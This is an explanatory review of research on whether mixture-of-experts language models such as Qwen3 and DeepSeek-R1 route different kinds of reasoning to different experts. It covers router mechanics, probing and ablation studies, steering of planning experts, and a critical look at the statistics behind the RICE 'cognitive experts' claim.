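# Whether mixture-of-experts models divide reasoning into different kinds across their experts, and how one could tell

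## How an expert is chosen, and what a reasoning mode would be

A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model is a language model that contains many parallel sub-networks, called experts, and runs only a few of them on each token (a word or part of a word). Developers can therefore enlarge the model without a matching rise in computation per token. *Rethinking Routing Exploration in Modern Mixture-of-Experts* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes MoE as a core architecture of the DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen model families. Many of these models write out a reasoning trace before they answer. Researchers who recorded which experts run during the trace found that the selection changes with what the model is writing. This raises the question of whether the experts divide reasoning into kinds, perhaps with one group for deduction and others for arithmetic or planning. Specialists disagree even about what experts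 specialise in more generally. According to *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), some studies report experts that favour particular domains, while others attribute the selection mainly to the identity of the token or to syntax.

### From a token's vector to eight experts

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. The model represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. In every layer, an attention step mixes in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network then transforms each token's vector separately. An ordinary ("dense") model has one feed-forward network per layer, and every token goes through all of it. An MoE layer replaces that network with a set of feed-forward networks, called experts.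 A small learned function, the router, scores the experts for each token and selects the highest-scoring ones.

Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open-weight model from Alibaba's Qwen team, is a convenient example because much of the research on reasoning and routing uses it. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (Qwen, 2025) lists 48 layers with 128 experts each, and the router selects 8 experts per token in each layer. Each token therefore uses 384 of the model's 6,144 experts. Qwen's model card for a later release gives 30.5 billion parameters in total, with 3.3 billion active at a time.

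In one layer the computation runs as follows. The token arrives as a vector $h$ of 2,048 numbers. The router is a matrix $W$ with one row per expert, and multiplying it by the vector gives 128 scores, $z = Wh$. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that sum to 1:

$$p_e = \frac{\exp(z_e)}{\sum_{j=1}^{128} \exp(z_j)}$$

The router keeps the eight experts with the largest probabilities, the set $S$, and the other 120 do not run. It rescales the eight probabilities to sum to 1. Each selected expert $E_e$ then computes its own output from the same vector $h$, and the layer adds these outputs together in proportion to their weights:

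$$\text{MoE}(h) = \sum_{e \in S} g_e\, E_e(h), \qquad g_e = \frac{p_e}{\sum_{j \in S} p_j}$$

For example, a layer might have four experts and run the two with the highest scores. Scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1 become probabilities of about 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03. The layer runs the first two experts, rescales their probabilities to about 0.73 and 0.27 so that they add up to 1, and uses these as weights when it sums the two outputs.

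Qwen3 rescales the selected experts' probabilities, while DeepSeekMoE and the older Qwen1.5-MoE use the raw values. ElKady, Radwan and Raza (2026) explain in *Mixture-of-Experts* that when the router spreads its probability thinly over all the experts, the selected few hold only a small share of it, so the layer's output would shrink without rescaling. In either variant, counting how often the router selects an expert ignores how much weight the expert then receives, so a selection with a weight of 0.02 counts the same as one with a weight of 0.5.

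The router selects experts separately for every token in every layer, not for a whole sentence or argument. Two neighbouring tokens can go to quite different experts. The same word can also go to different experts in different contexts, because attention has already mixed the context into its vector. Each time, the router picks 8 experts from 128, which can be done in about 1.4 trillion ways. *DeepSeekMoE* (2024) argued for many small experts instead of a few large ones partly because they allow so many combinations, with 4,426,165,368 ways to pick even 8 from 64. A kind of reasoning might therefore correspond to a combination of experts without corresponding to any single one.

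An expert's number identifies it only within its own layer. Expert 12 in layer 5 and expert 12 in layer 30 are different networks with different weights, and renumbering the experts in a layer, together with the rows of its router, would not change the model's output. *Routes of Reasoning* (Wang, Fayyaz and Peng, 2026) states that expert identities belong to one layer of one model. ElKady and colleagues seem to have overlooked this in their audit of a model that handles sound, video and text. They listed the 20 most active experts for audio in layers 1–28 and again in layers 29–48, found 18 in common, and concluded that the same experts handle audio throughout the network. This doesn't follow, because the two ranges of layers contain different experts and the lists match only in their numbers.

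### Shared experts

Some models also have shared experts, which process every token regardless of what the router selects. Their output is added to that of the selected experts. *DeepSeekMoE* combined shared experts with many small routed ones. The shared experts are meant to hold what nearly all text requires, such as common patterns of language, so that each routed expert doesn't have to learn it separately. Qwen3 has no shared experts, but Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a successor, has one per layer alongside 256 routed experts.

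A model can depend heavily on its shared experts. Li, Ma and colleagues trained a small model with 66 experts per layer, two of them shared, and set the output of one expert at a time to zero. Losing a shared expert damaged the model's predictions far more than losing a routed one. They also replaced the router with random selection, one layer at a time, and in the early and middle layers this did much less harm than in a matching model without shared experts. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2025) likewise describes shared experts as hubs where responsibility for many different tasks is concentrated. Routing records contain no information about shared experts, which are always on, so Wang and colleagues leave them out of their routing analysis. If a shared expert did most of a model's deduction, a study of the router alone would miss it.

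### Why no expert has an assigned speciality

The word "expert" comes from Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues (1991), in *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts*. They trained several small networks together with a "gating network" that determined which of them handled each case. The task was to distinguish four vowels using two acoustic measurements of recordings from 75 speakers. Each expert could draw only one straight dividing line. At the start, all the experts received the same share of every case and moved towards the same compromise line. Then small differences between them grew, and in the run that the paper illustrates, one expert learned to separate the first pair of similar vowels while two others learned to separate the second pair. Jacobs and colleagues had not assigned these pairs to the experts. An earlier system by Hampshire and Waibel had trained each network on a subtask that its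 designers picked in advance, and Jacobs and colleagues presented theirs as a way to avoid that step. "Expert" thus meant a network responsible for one region of the inputs, which it acquired by competing with the other networks during training.

The same experiment exposed a difficulty that still shapes MoE training. With four or eight experts available, all but two or three ended up with practically no cases. An expert that does slightly better early on receives more tokens, learns more from them and so attracts more still. In a large model this wastes most of the parameters. It also slows the hardware, because developers spread the experts over many processors, and the whole layer waits for the busiest. *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (2017), which brought the sparse MoE layer into modern use, therefore added a penalty for uneven loads. Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Demons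 in the Detail*, give the form now in common use:

$$L_{\text{balance}} = N \sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i P_i$$

Here $N$ is the number of experts, $f_i$ is the fraction of tokens that go to expert $i$, and $P_i$ is the average probability that the router gives it. The sum is 1 if each token goes to one expert and the load is perfectly even, and $N$ if every token goes to the same expert with probability 1. Training adds a small multiple of this quantity to the main objective; *OLMoE* (2024), the report on a fully open MoE model, used a weight of 0.01. Another balancing method, which *Function Over Form* (2026) includes in its comparison, adds no loss term. It keeps an adjustable bias for each expert and updates it according to how far the expert's load is from the average.

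Balancing works against specialisation, and how strongly depends partly on how much text the balance is measured over. Qiu and colleagues point out that most training software measures it within a micro-batch, the handful of text sequences that one processor handles at a time. Those sequences often come from a single domain. If they are all code, the penalty pushes the router to spread code evenly over all the experts. The team compared this with balancing over the whole training batch, which mixes many domains. With micro-batch balancing, no expert's selection frequency on code or mathematics exceeded 0.15, while with whole-batch balancing many experts exceeded 0.2 on mathematics. Qwen3 uses whole-batch balancing. Balancing may therefore explain why a model's experts show no preference for any kind of text, and a finding about one model may not apply to another.

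The main part of the training objective rewards accurate prediction of the next token, and the balancing part concerns only how many tokens each expert gets. Neither part contains a label such as "deduction" or "planning". Later training on mathematics and coding problems rewards good answers, again without assigning any expert a role. Any division of labour among the experts comes from this training and need not match the categories a human would choose. *Beyond Benchmarks* finds that experts are hard to interpret in practice as independent units for particular tasks.

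### Three ways to sort a passage of reasoning

To look for a division by kind of reasoning, researchers must first sort text into kinds. They have done this in three ways, and texts grouped together under one may be separated under another.

Inference type classifies reasoning by its form. *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?* (2025) takes its scheme from the philosopher Charles Peirce, who in 1878 distinguished deduction, induction and abduction. In the definition that *From Efficiency to Adaptivity* (2025) uses, reasoning is deductive if every step follows logically from the input and the earlier steps, so that the answer cannot be false when the premises are true. Induction draws a general rule from examples, and abduction looks for the most plausible explanation of what one has observed. The boundaries between these types are uncertain even in theory. *Wiring the 'Why'* (2026), a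 survey of abduction in language models, notes that people use deduction within abduction to check whether a hypothesis entails the data, and it reports that some philosophers doubt whether induction and abduction are distinct. Arithmetic also overlaps with deduction. A correct subtraction meets the definition of deduction, so a model with separate "deduction experts" and "arithmetic experts" would have to handle a special case of deduction separately from the rest.

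Step role classifies a passage by what it does in a solution. The best-known scheme goes back to Alan Schoenfeld, who studied recordings of students and mathematicians thinking aloud and divided their work into episodes such as analysing, planning, implementing and verifying. In *Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2025) extended his list to eight episodes and applied it to 410,991 sentences by 15 models. They labelled 7,067 sentences by hand and used GPT-5 to label the rest. GPT-5's labels matched theirs on 86% of the hand-labelled sentences. Wang and colleagues use six roles: planning, execution, restatement, fact, reflection and conclusion. Their "execution" covers any new calculation, deduction or construction, so their scheme cannot separate deduction from arithmetic.

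Subject matter is what the text is about. For example, Zhou and colleagues compare chat, mathematics, medicine, Chinese text and code. This label is the easiest to get, since it comes with the dataset, but it is the least closely tied to a kind of reasoning. A medical text may contain a dosage calculation, and much mathematical text consists of definitions.

A short algebra problem contains nearly all of this. In a trace printed by Wang and colleagues, Qwen3-30B-A3B is given a man's speed with the current (12 km/h) and the speed of the current (2 km/h), and must find his speed against the current. The table labels parts of the solution with the six roles and the inference types.

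| What the model writes | Step role | Inference type |
|---|---|---|
| Recalls that a current adds to speed one way and subtracts from it the other way | fact | none |
| Proposes an equation for the speed in still water, *v* | planning | none |
| Passes from *v* + 2 = 12 to *v* = 12 − 2 | execution | deduction |
| Works out that 12 − 2 is 10, and later that 10 − 2 is 8 | execution | arithmetic |
| Wonders whether that was right | reflection | none |

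The whole trace is about algebra. The deduction and the first subtraction are in the same sentence, so a single label for that sentence hides the difference between them, even though the router chose experts separately for every symbol. After reaching 8, the model derives it in three more ways, and the full text has 108 labelled segments.

The usual list of deduction, arithmetic and planning therefore mixes two classifications, since deduction and arithmetic are inference types and planning is a step role. If a study finds that different experts run during planning and execution, that is not evidence about whether deduction and arithmetic use different experts.

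### What would count as a reasoning mode

A reasoning mode here means a kind of reasoning that depends on machinery other kinds do not need. Sorting text into categories cannot by itself establish that dependence. Li, Fan and colleagues observe that sentences verifying a result contain words like "wrong", while sentences monitoring progress contain words like "confusing", and they cite this difference to support treating the two as "distinct reasoning modes". People also use different words when they check a sum than when they complain that they are lost, but this does not show that they use different parts of the brain. Claims about experts need evidence from inside the model, and four such claims, of increasing strength, are easily confused.

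The weakest is a routing association: the router selects an expert more often for one kind of reasoning than for other text. If a Qwen3 layer used its experts evenly, each would process 6.25% of tokens. Suppose one processes 6% of all tokens but 15% of those in planning sentences. Wang and colleagues rank experts by this kind of difference. The difference has several possible causes. Planning sentences are full of phrases like "let's" and "first", and an expert that responds to those phrases would show the same difference even if it had no role in planning.

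A stronger claim is that routing reveals the kind of reasoning, so that someone could identify it from the router's scores for a passage alone. Researchers test this with a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict a label from a model's internal values. An average difference is not enough for a probe to work well, because the pattern has to hold from one passage to the next, though the probe can combine slight preferences across many experts. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, lists ways a successful probe can still mislead. It may have picked up a feature that merely accompanies the one of interest, as word frequency accompanies part of speech. A sufficiently flexible probe can also score well by exploiting noise, and later layers may never use the information the probe finds. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) makes the last point about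 planning in stories, where a model's internal state may contain information about a future event even though that information plays no part in producing the event.

Showing that an expert affects the answer, then, requires interfering with it. Ablation means disabling a component to see what the model can no longer do. An expert can be disabled in several ways, which do not always give the same result. Steering means raising or lowering a component's influence while the model runs. Wang and colleagues do this by moving an expert's score above the highest or below the lowest in its layer. *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (2025) estimated how much each of the 256 experts in Mixtral 8x7B, an earlier MoE model, contributes to arithmetic, identifying languages and recalling capital cities. An effect on the answer has to exceed the effect of the same intervention on an equal number of randomly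 chosen experts, since almost any damage worsens performance. A missing effect is also hard to interpret. Seven other experts process the same token in the same layer, and one or more of them may supply what the disabled one did, which is a reason to disable experts in groups.

Even if removing an expert greatly reduced a model's accuracy on arithmetic, that would not settle whether the expert specializes in arithmetic reasoning. An expert that handles digits could have the same effect. The router would select it more often during arithmetic, its selection would be a good sign that the model was doing arithmetic, and the model would get sums wrong without it. But the model would also make mistakes with dates, page numbers and a logic puzzle with numbered premises, because it would have lost the use of digits.

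Only the strongest claim, that removing the experts harms one kind of reasoning and leaves the others intact, rules this out. Testing it also requires finding other experts whose removal has the reverse effect, because any damage can make a harder task fail first. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) give an example of such a pattern in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*. In six language models, they identified the neurons that mattered most for each of 46 tasks, disabled them, and tested the model on the other tasks. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9% on tasks in the same broad domain and 2.5% on tasks in different domains. The domains were language, formal reasoning, social reasoning and physical reasoning. Arithmetic, logic and code all count as formal reasoning, so the averages do not show whether arithmetic can be impaired without deduction, or the reverse.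 The study also used dense models, which have no experts to remove.

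## The case that experts serve particular reasoning steps

The most detailed evidence for a division of labour concerns the role each reasoning step plays. Wang and colleagues found that the router's scores show whether a model is planning, working something out or checking, and that largely the same experts are involved in mathematics, code and science. When they disabled experts associated with planning, the models stopped sooner and lost almost no accuracy. When they disabled experts associated with execution, a model began to struggle with simple arithmetic. There is much less evidence for an earlier claim that strengthening two "cognitive experts" makes the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 solve more problems.

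### Labelling the steps

Wang and colleagues began with 330 traces in which Qwen3-30B-A3B solved mathematics problems, from school word problems to the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong secondary-school students. They cut the traces into 78,955 sentences and clauses with a median length of 16 tokens. GPT-5.5, a language model from OpenAI, then labeled each segment with one of the six roles. It was given the full trace because the same equation can be a new result the first time it appears and a restatement later.

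A sentence that proposes a step counts as planning, and the sentence that carries it out counts as execution. A sentence that brings in a known theorem counts as fact, and one that questions an earlier step counts as reflection. A sentence that expresses satisfaction with a result counts as a conclusion, even if it contains no answer. Every token takes the label of its segment.

These labels are the weakest part of the study. The team reports no check of GPT-5.5's labels against human ones, whereas Li, Fan and colleagues did this check for their eight episodes. The team also acknowledges that planning and reflection are hard to separate when one sentence contains both a doubt and a proposal to look again. The instructions to GPT-5.5 listed typical phrases for some roles, such as "Let's" and "First, we need to" for planning, so the labels depended partly on wording from the start. After a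 pilot on 20 traces, the team revised the definitions so that a word like "Wait" would not be enough to label a segment as reflection. In the final labels, 29% of reflection segments contain no such marker of doubt, and 13% of execution segments contain one.

### Reading the role from the router's scores

In the first experiment, the team trained a probe to predict each token's role from the 128 router scores at one layer. They used 219 problems for training, another 49 to choose the layer and settings, and another 62 for testing.

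They measured success by macro-F1. For a single role, F1 combines the share of tokens the probe assigns to the role that belong to it with the share of the role's tokens that the probe finds. Macro-F1 is the plain average over the six roles, so a rare role counts as much as a common one, and a perfect probe scores 1. Always guessing the most common role would be right for about 40% of tokens but would score only 0.096, because its F1 on the other five roles is zero.

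A probe trained on the router scores from the best single layer reached 0.608. The same kind of probe reached 0.658 on the best layer of the residual stream, the running vector for a token to which each layer adds its output. In this model, that vector has 2,048 numbers and holds everything one layer passes to the next about the token. A probe trained on the combined router scores of nine neighbouring layers, 1,152 numbers in all, reached 0.659.

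The match is less surprising than it may sound, because a router computes its scores from the residual stream, and any information there about a step's role can easily appear in the scores too. In a further control, the team used a standard statistical method that takes no account of the router to compress the residual vectors of the same nine layers to 128 numbers each, which gave 0.657. The router's scores therefore contain about as much information on step roles as any good summary of the same size, which is a reason not to conclude that the router is built around these roles.

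The probe's input also included the scores of the 120 experts that did not run. A stricter version used only which experts the router selected in four layers, averaged over each segment. It reached 0.701 on new traces from the same dataset, again compared with 0.096 for the majority guess. The nine-layer probe reached 0.731 when it was also scored on whole segments, which gives higher results than scoring single tokens. So the selection of experts also differs with the role, and it contains most of the information about the role that the full scores do.

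### Checks for wording

Wang and colleagues checked in two ways whether the probe was merely recognising stock phrases such as "Let's" and "Wait".

First, they trained rival probes on the text, with the same neighbouring segments as context. Word counts, weighted towards rarer words, gave 0.566. The model's input embeddings, the fixed vectors it assigns to tokens before any processing, gave 0.624, and position in the trace gave 0.124. Router scores gave 0.709, so they contain information that a segment's individual words do not. That information must still be in the text, because GPT-5.5 assigned the labels from the text alone. The check supports the view that the scores depend on words in context, but it does not show how much of that context amounts to reasoning.

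Second, they left out the first five tokens of each segment. On segments of at least six tokens, the remaining tokens gave 0.677, the first five alone gave 0.626, and the full segment gave 0.693. This suggests that the signal is not confined to the opening words, but the check is limited because attention has already mixed those words into the vectors of the tokens that follow. The router's scores for the tenth token of a sentence can depend on the "Wait" at its start. Rewriting the sentence without "Wait" would be a cleaner test.

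### The same experts in six datasets

If the associations came from quirks of one dataset, they should disappear in another. The team collected 330 traces from each of six datasets, two on mathematics and the others on code, science, general knowledge and common sense. For each role in each dataset, they ranked the experts in a layer by how much more often the router selected them in that role than in the dataset as a whole.

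The rankings were similar across datasets. In layer 12, the top-ten lists for the same role in two different datasets typically shared nearly seven experts, compared with three or four when the team shuffled the labels within each trace. For planning, reflection and conclusion, six of the ten experts were on the list in all six datasets. The experts on these lists also received 15–23% of the total routing weight, whereas ten experts out of 128 would get about 8% if the weight were split equally.

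The team then used the lists to predict roles across datasets. They took a role's top ten experts from one dataset and ranked the segments of another by how often their tokens went to those experts. They scored the ranking by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen segment with the role ranks above a randomly chosen segment without it. Guessing would score 0.5. At layer 36, the mean AUC over all pairs of datasets was 0.768, and it fell to about 0.725 when the team left out the first five tokens. Wang and colleagues note that words later in the segment that give away its role could still account for some of this result.

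Transfer varied considerably by role. It was 0.863 for reflection, 0.811 for conclusion and 0.745 for restatement, but only 0.631 for execution. The low figure for execution weakens the case for calculation experts, because execution is the role that includes calculation. Execution may score low because it combines different activities, such as solving an equation, tracing a program and drawing an inference about a chemical reaction. It is also probably the most common role, so it makes up a large part of the dataset average with which the method compares it, and this could make its experts stand out less. Separating these explanations would require labels that divide execution into kinds, which the study does not have.

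### Steering the router

Up to this point the evidence consists of associations. To see whether the experts affect what the model does, Wang and colleagues changed the router's scores as the model wrote. They first take the logarithm of each expert's probability, $s_e = \log p_e$, and then replace the values of the chosen experts:

$$\tilde{s}_e = \begin{cases} \max_j s_j + \epsilon & \text{to activate expert } e \\ \min_j s_j - \epsilon & \text{to deactivate expert } e \\ s_e & \text{for all other experts} \end{cases}$$

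Here $\epsilon$ is a small positive number. The router then picks and weights experts in the usual way. In a layer that runs the top two of four experts, deactivating the first moves it to last place, so the layer still runs two experts, now the second and third.

The tests covered four models (Gemma-4, Qwen3-30B-A3B, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and GPT-OSS-120B) and four benchmarks, two in mathematics and one each in science and cryptography. For each of the 16 combinations, the team tried different sets of experts on separate development problems, kept the best set, and then ran the test. The edited models wrote fewer tokens in all 16 cases. The median reduction was 30.4%, and the largest was 63.3%, for Qwen3.6 on cryptography. Accuracy stayed the same or rose in 14 cases and fell by at most 0.5 points in the other two.

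Two comparisons make the result more convincing. Editing the same number of randomly chosen experts lengthened the output in 14 of the 16 cases and often reduced accuracy, so the shorter traces depend on which experts the team disabled. A written instruction to reason concisely and skip unnecessary checks cut fewer tokens than the edit in every case.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report something similar in *TempoMoE* for models that handle images as well as text. They gave each model the same image and question with two prompts, one asking for a direct answer and one for step-by-step reasoning, and looked for experts whose weight differed between the two. In Kimi-VL, disabling two "slow" experts shortened the output by about 52 tokens on new questions, and disabling two "fast" ones lengthened it by about 37. They had kept only candidates that changed the length in the expected direction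 when disabled, but they did not use the new questions to choose them. The effects are modest for a model that averaged 626 tokens on their benchmarks. These effects concern how long a model reasons and provide little evidence about which steps the reasoning contains.

### Planning experts and calculation experts

Wang and colleagues selected 16 sets, all of which suppressed planning experts. This is surprising at first, because the waste in long traces seems to consist of checking, and a model appears to need planning. To find out why, they suppressed the experts for one role at a time in Qwen3-30B-A3B on 100 competition problems from MATH500.

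Suppressing 200 planning experts, about 3% of the model's experts, cut the number of tokens by 22%. Suppressing reflection experts lengthened the traces by 5%. Suppressing restatement experts lengthened them by only 1%, but the model did more than twice as many rounds of checking after reaching its answer. Suppressing execution experts lengthened the traces by 52%, and stronger suppression reduced accuracy to 40%.

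One problem that illustrates the differences asks how many battalions of 4 upper-class and 8 lower-class soldiers one can form from 5 upper-class and 10 lower-class soldiers. The answer is 5 × 45 = 225. The table gives a single run for each condition.

| Experts suppressed | Tokens written | Sentence that gives the answer | Rounds of re-checking | Planning sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,494 | 31 | 4 | 10 |
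| 200 planning | 1,076 | 30 | 2 | 7 |
| 100 reflection | 1,579 | 38 | 4 | 15 |
| 100 restatement | 1,866 | 43 | 5 | 15 |
| 30 execution | 1,758 | 64 | 4 | 14 |
| 100 execution | 16,384 (the limit) | none | none | 40 |

With no experts suppressed, the model got the 45 quickly by noting that choosing 8 soldiers from 10 is the same as leaving out 2. With 30 execution experts suppressed, it followed the same plan but did the arithmetic the long way, writing out 10! as 3,628,800 and 8! as 40,320 and finding the quotient by adding up multiples of 80,640. It still got 225, but took about twice as many sentences. With 100 suppressed, it never got past the first factor and repeated a meaningless multiplication until it ran out of tokens. Wang and colleagues describe this as a loss of fluency in simple arithmetic.

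This is the closest the research comes to finding separate experts for planning and calculation. Suppressing one set of experts changed how often the model opened a new round of work but not its arithmetic, while suppressing the other damaged the arithmetic but not the plan. The result falls short of a double dissociation, in which removing A harms task 1 but not task 2 and removing B does the reverse, because the team did not test planning and arithmetic separately. They judged the effects by length and overall accuracy, and the account of the arithmetic relies mainly on reading traces.

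The execution result also has simpler possible explanations. The comparison with random experts covered only the sets chosen to shorten traces, which all target planning, and not the execution experts. Random edits also tended to lengthen the output and reduce accuracy, so any edit of that size might have caused part of the 52%. The execution experts may just handle digits. Since "execution" includes deduction, the study doesn't show whether the model's deduction got worse along with its arithmetic.

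### What the planning experts control

The model still planned after its planning experts were suppressed, writing seven planning sentences in the battalion problem, compared with ten before. If planning depended on these experts, it should have broken down, as arithmetic did under the stronger suppression of the execution experts.

Unmodified models reach a first answer early, at a median of 8% of the way through the trace for Qwen3.6, 11% for Qwen3 and 21% for Gemma-4. Most of the rest is checking, and each round of checking starts with a small plan such as "Let me check again". Between 82% and 88% of all planning sentences come after the first answer. The team located the effect by cutting Qwen3.6's traces for 100 MATH500 problems right after the first answer and suppressing the planning experts on only one side of the cut.

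Suppression before the cut did almost nothing. The model reached its first answer after 422 tokens instead of 441, then kept checking for as long as usual. Suppression after the cut saved as many tokens as suppression throughout. It also raised accuracy from 84% to 97%, but in the main tests the same edit improved Qwen3.6's accuracy on MATH500 by only 0.4 points. The larger gain probably has to do with the cut experiment's limit of 16,384 tokens, which a model that keeps checking can use up before it gives a final answer.

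A finer experiment examined the next plan itself. The team found 314 places after the first answer where a new stage was about to begin, went back about 16 tokens, and had Qwen3.6 write the next 170 or so twice from the same random seed, once with normal routing and once with the planning experts suppressed. With normal routing, the first plan opened a new approach in 23 cases and wrapped up in another 23. With the experts suppressed, it opened a new approach in 11 cases and wrapped up in 68. These counts come from keywords such as "alternative" and "final", and the remaining cases fit neither group. Suppression also raised the share of runs in which the model ended its reasoning within the window from 5% to 17%. When the team suppressed the experts only during the preceding stage, the model ended its reasoning hardly more often than normal, because it went on to do the postponed check.

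These experts thus seem to affect whether the model carries on or stops once it has an answer. They might, for example, make phrases like "Alternatively" more likely. Planning how to reach that answer appears not to need them. Wang and colleagues write that the associations "do not by themselves establish what an expert causally controls". The method reduces the computation that reasoning takes, but they add that boosting the experts for a role did not reliably improve accuracy.

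An experiment on a related question shows that this caution is warranted. In *RouteVerify*, Du, Rossi and Hu (2026) asked nine MoE models to judge whether a step in a solution was correct. In the eight models they probed, the router's scores distinguished correct steps from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.80 to 0.88. When they replaced the scores in every layer with scores recorded on a different solution, the judgment shifted in all nine models. These results suggest, but do not establish, that the scores' information about correctness influenced the judgment.

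Du and colleagues also compared two replacements for the router's scores on the same input, one taken from a correct step and one from a wrong step. If the information about correctness caused the change in judgment, the scores from the wrong step should push the judgment further towards "incorrect". They did so in only one of the nine models, GPT-OSS-20B. The test was sensitive enough to find such a difference, because swapping the residual stream at a single layer produced it in eight of the nine. So even when a label can be read from the router's scores and changing the scores alters the behaviour, the label information may not be what causes the change. The evidence from steering planning experts is stronger, since the team chose the experts by role and steering random ones had the opposite effect. But the fact that the router selects these experts during planning doesn't establish that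 they do the planning.

### RICE and its two "cognitive experts"

A different group made the earlier claim in May 2025. *Two Experts Are All You Need for Steering Thinking* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), presented at NeurIPS 2025, proposed a method called RICE, short for "reinforcing cognitive experts". A study of word senses had suggested that DeepSeek-R1's router responds to meaning, and Mengru Wang and colleagues looked for experts tied to thinking. They call the cognitive expert a hypothetical construct and offer only empirical support for it.

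DeepSeek-R1 writes a special marker when it starts reasoning and another when it stops. RICE searches for experts that run at the opening marker and seldom elsewhere, using a measure called normalised pointwise mutual information (nPMI). Pointwise mutual information compares how often an expert $E$ runs at a marker $x$ with how often it runs in general, and nPMI divides this by the largest value it could take:

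$$\text{nPMI}(x, E) = \frac{\log_2 \dfrac{p(E \mid x)}{p(E)}}{-\log_2 p(x, E)}$$

The result is 1 if the marker and the expert always occur together, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they never coincide.

Suppose there are 30 traces with 300,000 tokens in total, and each trace has one opening marker. An expert runs 270 times, 27 of them at opening markers. It runs at 27/30 = 0.9 of the markers but on only 270/300,000 = 0.0009 of all tokens. The ratio is 1,000, whose base-2 logarithm is about 9.97. The joint probability is 27/300,000 = 0.00009, and its negative base-2 logarithm is about 13.44. Dividing 9.97 by 13.44 gives an nPMI of about 0.74.

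The expert in this example runs on fewer than one in a thousand of the other tokens, so it is nearly absent from the reasoning that follows the marker. An expert that ran at all 30 markers and also on 3% of the remaining tokens, the average share in DeepSeek-R1, would score only about 0.38. A high nPMI therefore identifies an expert that responds to one special token. Separate evidence is needed to show whether such an expert has anything to do with thinking.

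RICE's final score is the nPMI for the opening marker minus the nPMI for the closing marker and for the word "Alternatively", to favour experts that start reasoning over those that end it or change course. On DeepSeek-R1's answers to the 30 problems of AIME 2024, the two highest scorers were expert 182 in layer 39 and expert 126 in layer 29. The same two scored highest on physics questions. Whenever the router selected one of them, Mengru Wang and colleagues multiplied its weight by 64. Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 73.3% to 83.3%.

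### How solid is the ten-point gain?

With 30 problems, a rise of ten points means 25 correct answers instead of 22. The standard error of a score of 73.3% on 30 problems is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.733 \times 0.267}{30}} \approx 0.081,$$

or about 8 points. Both runs used the same problems, which makes the comparison somewhat sharper than two separate samples would. But even if the steering fixed three problems and spoiled none, three changes all in one direction would occur by chance one time in four.

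Mengru Wang and colleagues also chose their settings using the same 30 problems. They tried one to five experts with nine multipliers, 45 combinations in all, and adopted one of the best. With two experts, multipliers of 4, 8 and 16 gave 83.3%, 73.3% and 80.0%. There is no obvious reason for the score to fall ten points when the multiplier doubles and then recover most of the loss when it doubles again, so swings of this size are probably noise. Picking the top score from 45 noisy ones would produce an apparent gain even if the experts did nothing useful.

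AIME 2025 is a fairer test, because the experts and the multiplier were already fixed. DeepSeek-R1's score rose from 63.3% to 73.3%, again a gain of three problems. Qwen3-235B, a larger relative of Qwen3-30B-A3B, went from 66.7% to 73.3% using two of its own experts. These gains support the case, though a prompt asking DeepSeek-R1 for clear and complete steps also raised its score to 73.3%.

These figures come from greedy decoding, in which the model always writes the most probable next token and so gives one answer per problem. An appendix to the paper reports a much larger test with 16 randomly sampled answers per problem.

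| Model and test | Greedy, unmodified → steered | Average of 16 samples, unmodified → steered |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, AIME 2024 | 73.3 → 83.3 | 74.8 → 76.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1, AIME 2025 | 63.3 → 73.3 | 68.5 → 67.7 |
| Qwen3-235B, AIME 2024 | 86.7 → 86.7 | 84.0 → 85.0 |
| Qwen3-235B, AIME 2025 | 66.7 → 73.3 | 82.7 → 82.1 |

With random sampling, the gains almost vanish, and on AIME 2025 both models do slightly worse with steering. Mengru Wang and colleagues suggest that sampling dilutes the effect. More likely, the greedy gains were largely luck, since each sampled average is based on 480 answers, compared with 30 for each greedy score. On AIME 2025, the unmodified Qwen3-235B with sampling also scores over nine points higher than the steered version with greedy decoding, so the greedy score was a poor measure of that model's ability.

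DeepSeek-R1 rescales the weights of its selected experts to sum to 1. If an expert has a weight of 0.1, multiplying it by 64 gives 6.4, and the weights in the layer now sum to 7.3. The multiplier thus makes the layer's whole routed contribution much larger, besides favouring one expert. Another appendix reports that when the team rescaled the weights after the multiplication, the expert still dominated its layer, but accuracy on AIME 2025 stayed at 63.3%. The improvement on that benchmark seems to have depended on the abnormally large output, which makes it harder to attribute to the thinking expert's greater share of the weight.

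The experts do not sort neatly by subject either. The pair chosen on physics lowered physics accuracy from 91.9% to 89.5%, while the pair chosen on chemistry raised it to 95.4%. The list for Qwen3-235B contains an error. Its mathematics row repeats DeepSeek-R1's and includes expert 182, but Qwen3-235B has only 128 experts per layer. The steering experiments on Qwen3-235B used a different pair, both of which exist in the model.

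### Later tests of RICE

Three later groups tested RICE as a baseline for their own methods, with mixed results. *Ban&Pick* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports small gains from RICE for two Qwen3 models on all six of its benchmarks. On AIME 2024, averaged over five runs, RICE raised Qwen3-30B-A3B's score from 80.67% to 83.33% and Qwen3-235B's from 84.67% to 86.67%.

Do, Le and Tran (2026) found less consistent results in *Do Domain-specific Experts exist in MoE-based LLMs?* On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, RICE raised GPT-OSS-120B's average over four subjects from 69.8% to 82.1% but lowered GPT-OSS-20B's from 63.4% to 61.0%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, it lowered Qwen3-30B-Thinking's average from 51.9% to 36.4%. Chen and colleagues had found a two-point gain on the same questions with Qwen3-30B-A3B, from a baseline of 65.66%. The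 gap between the baselines suggests that the two groups ran their tests quite differently, so either result is weak evidence on its own.

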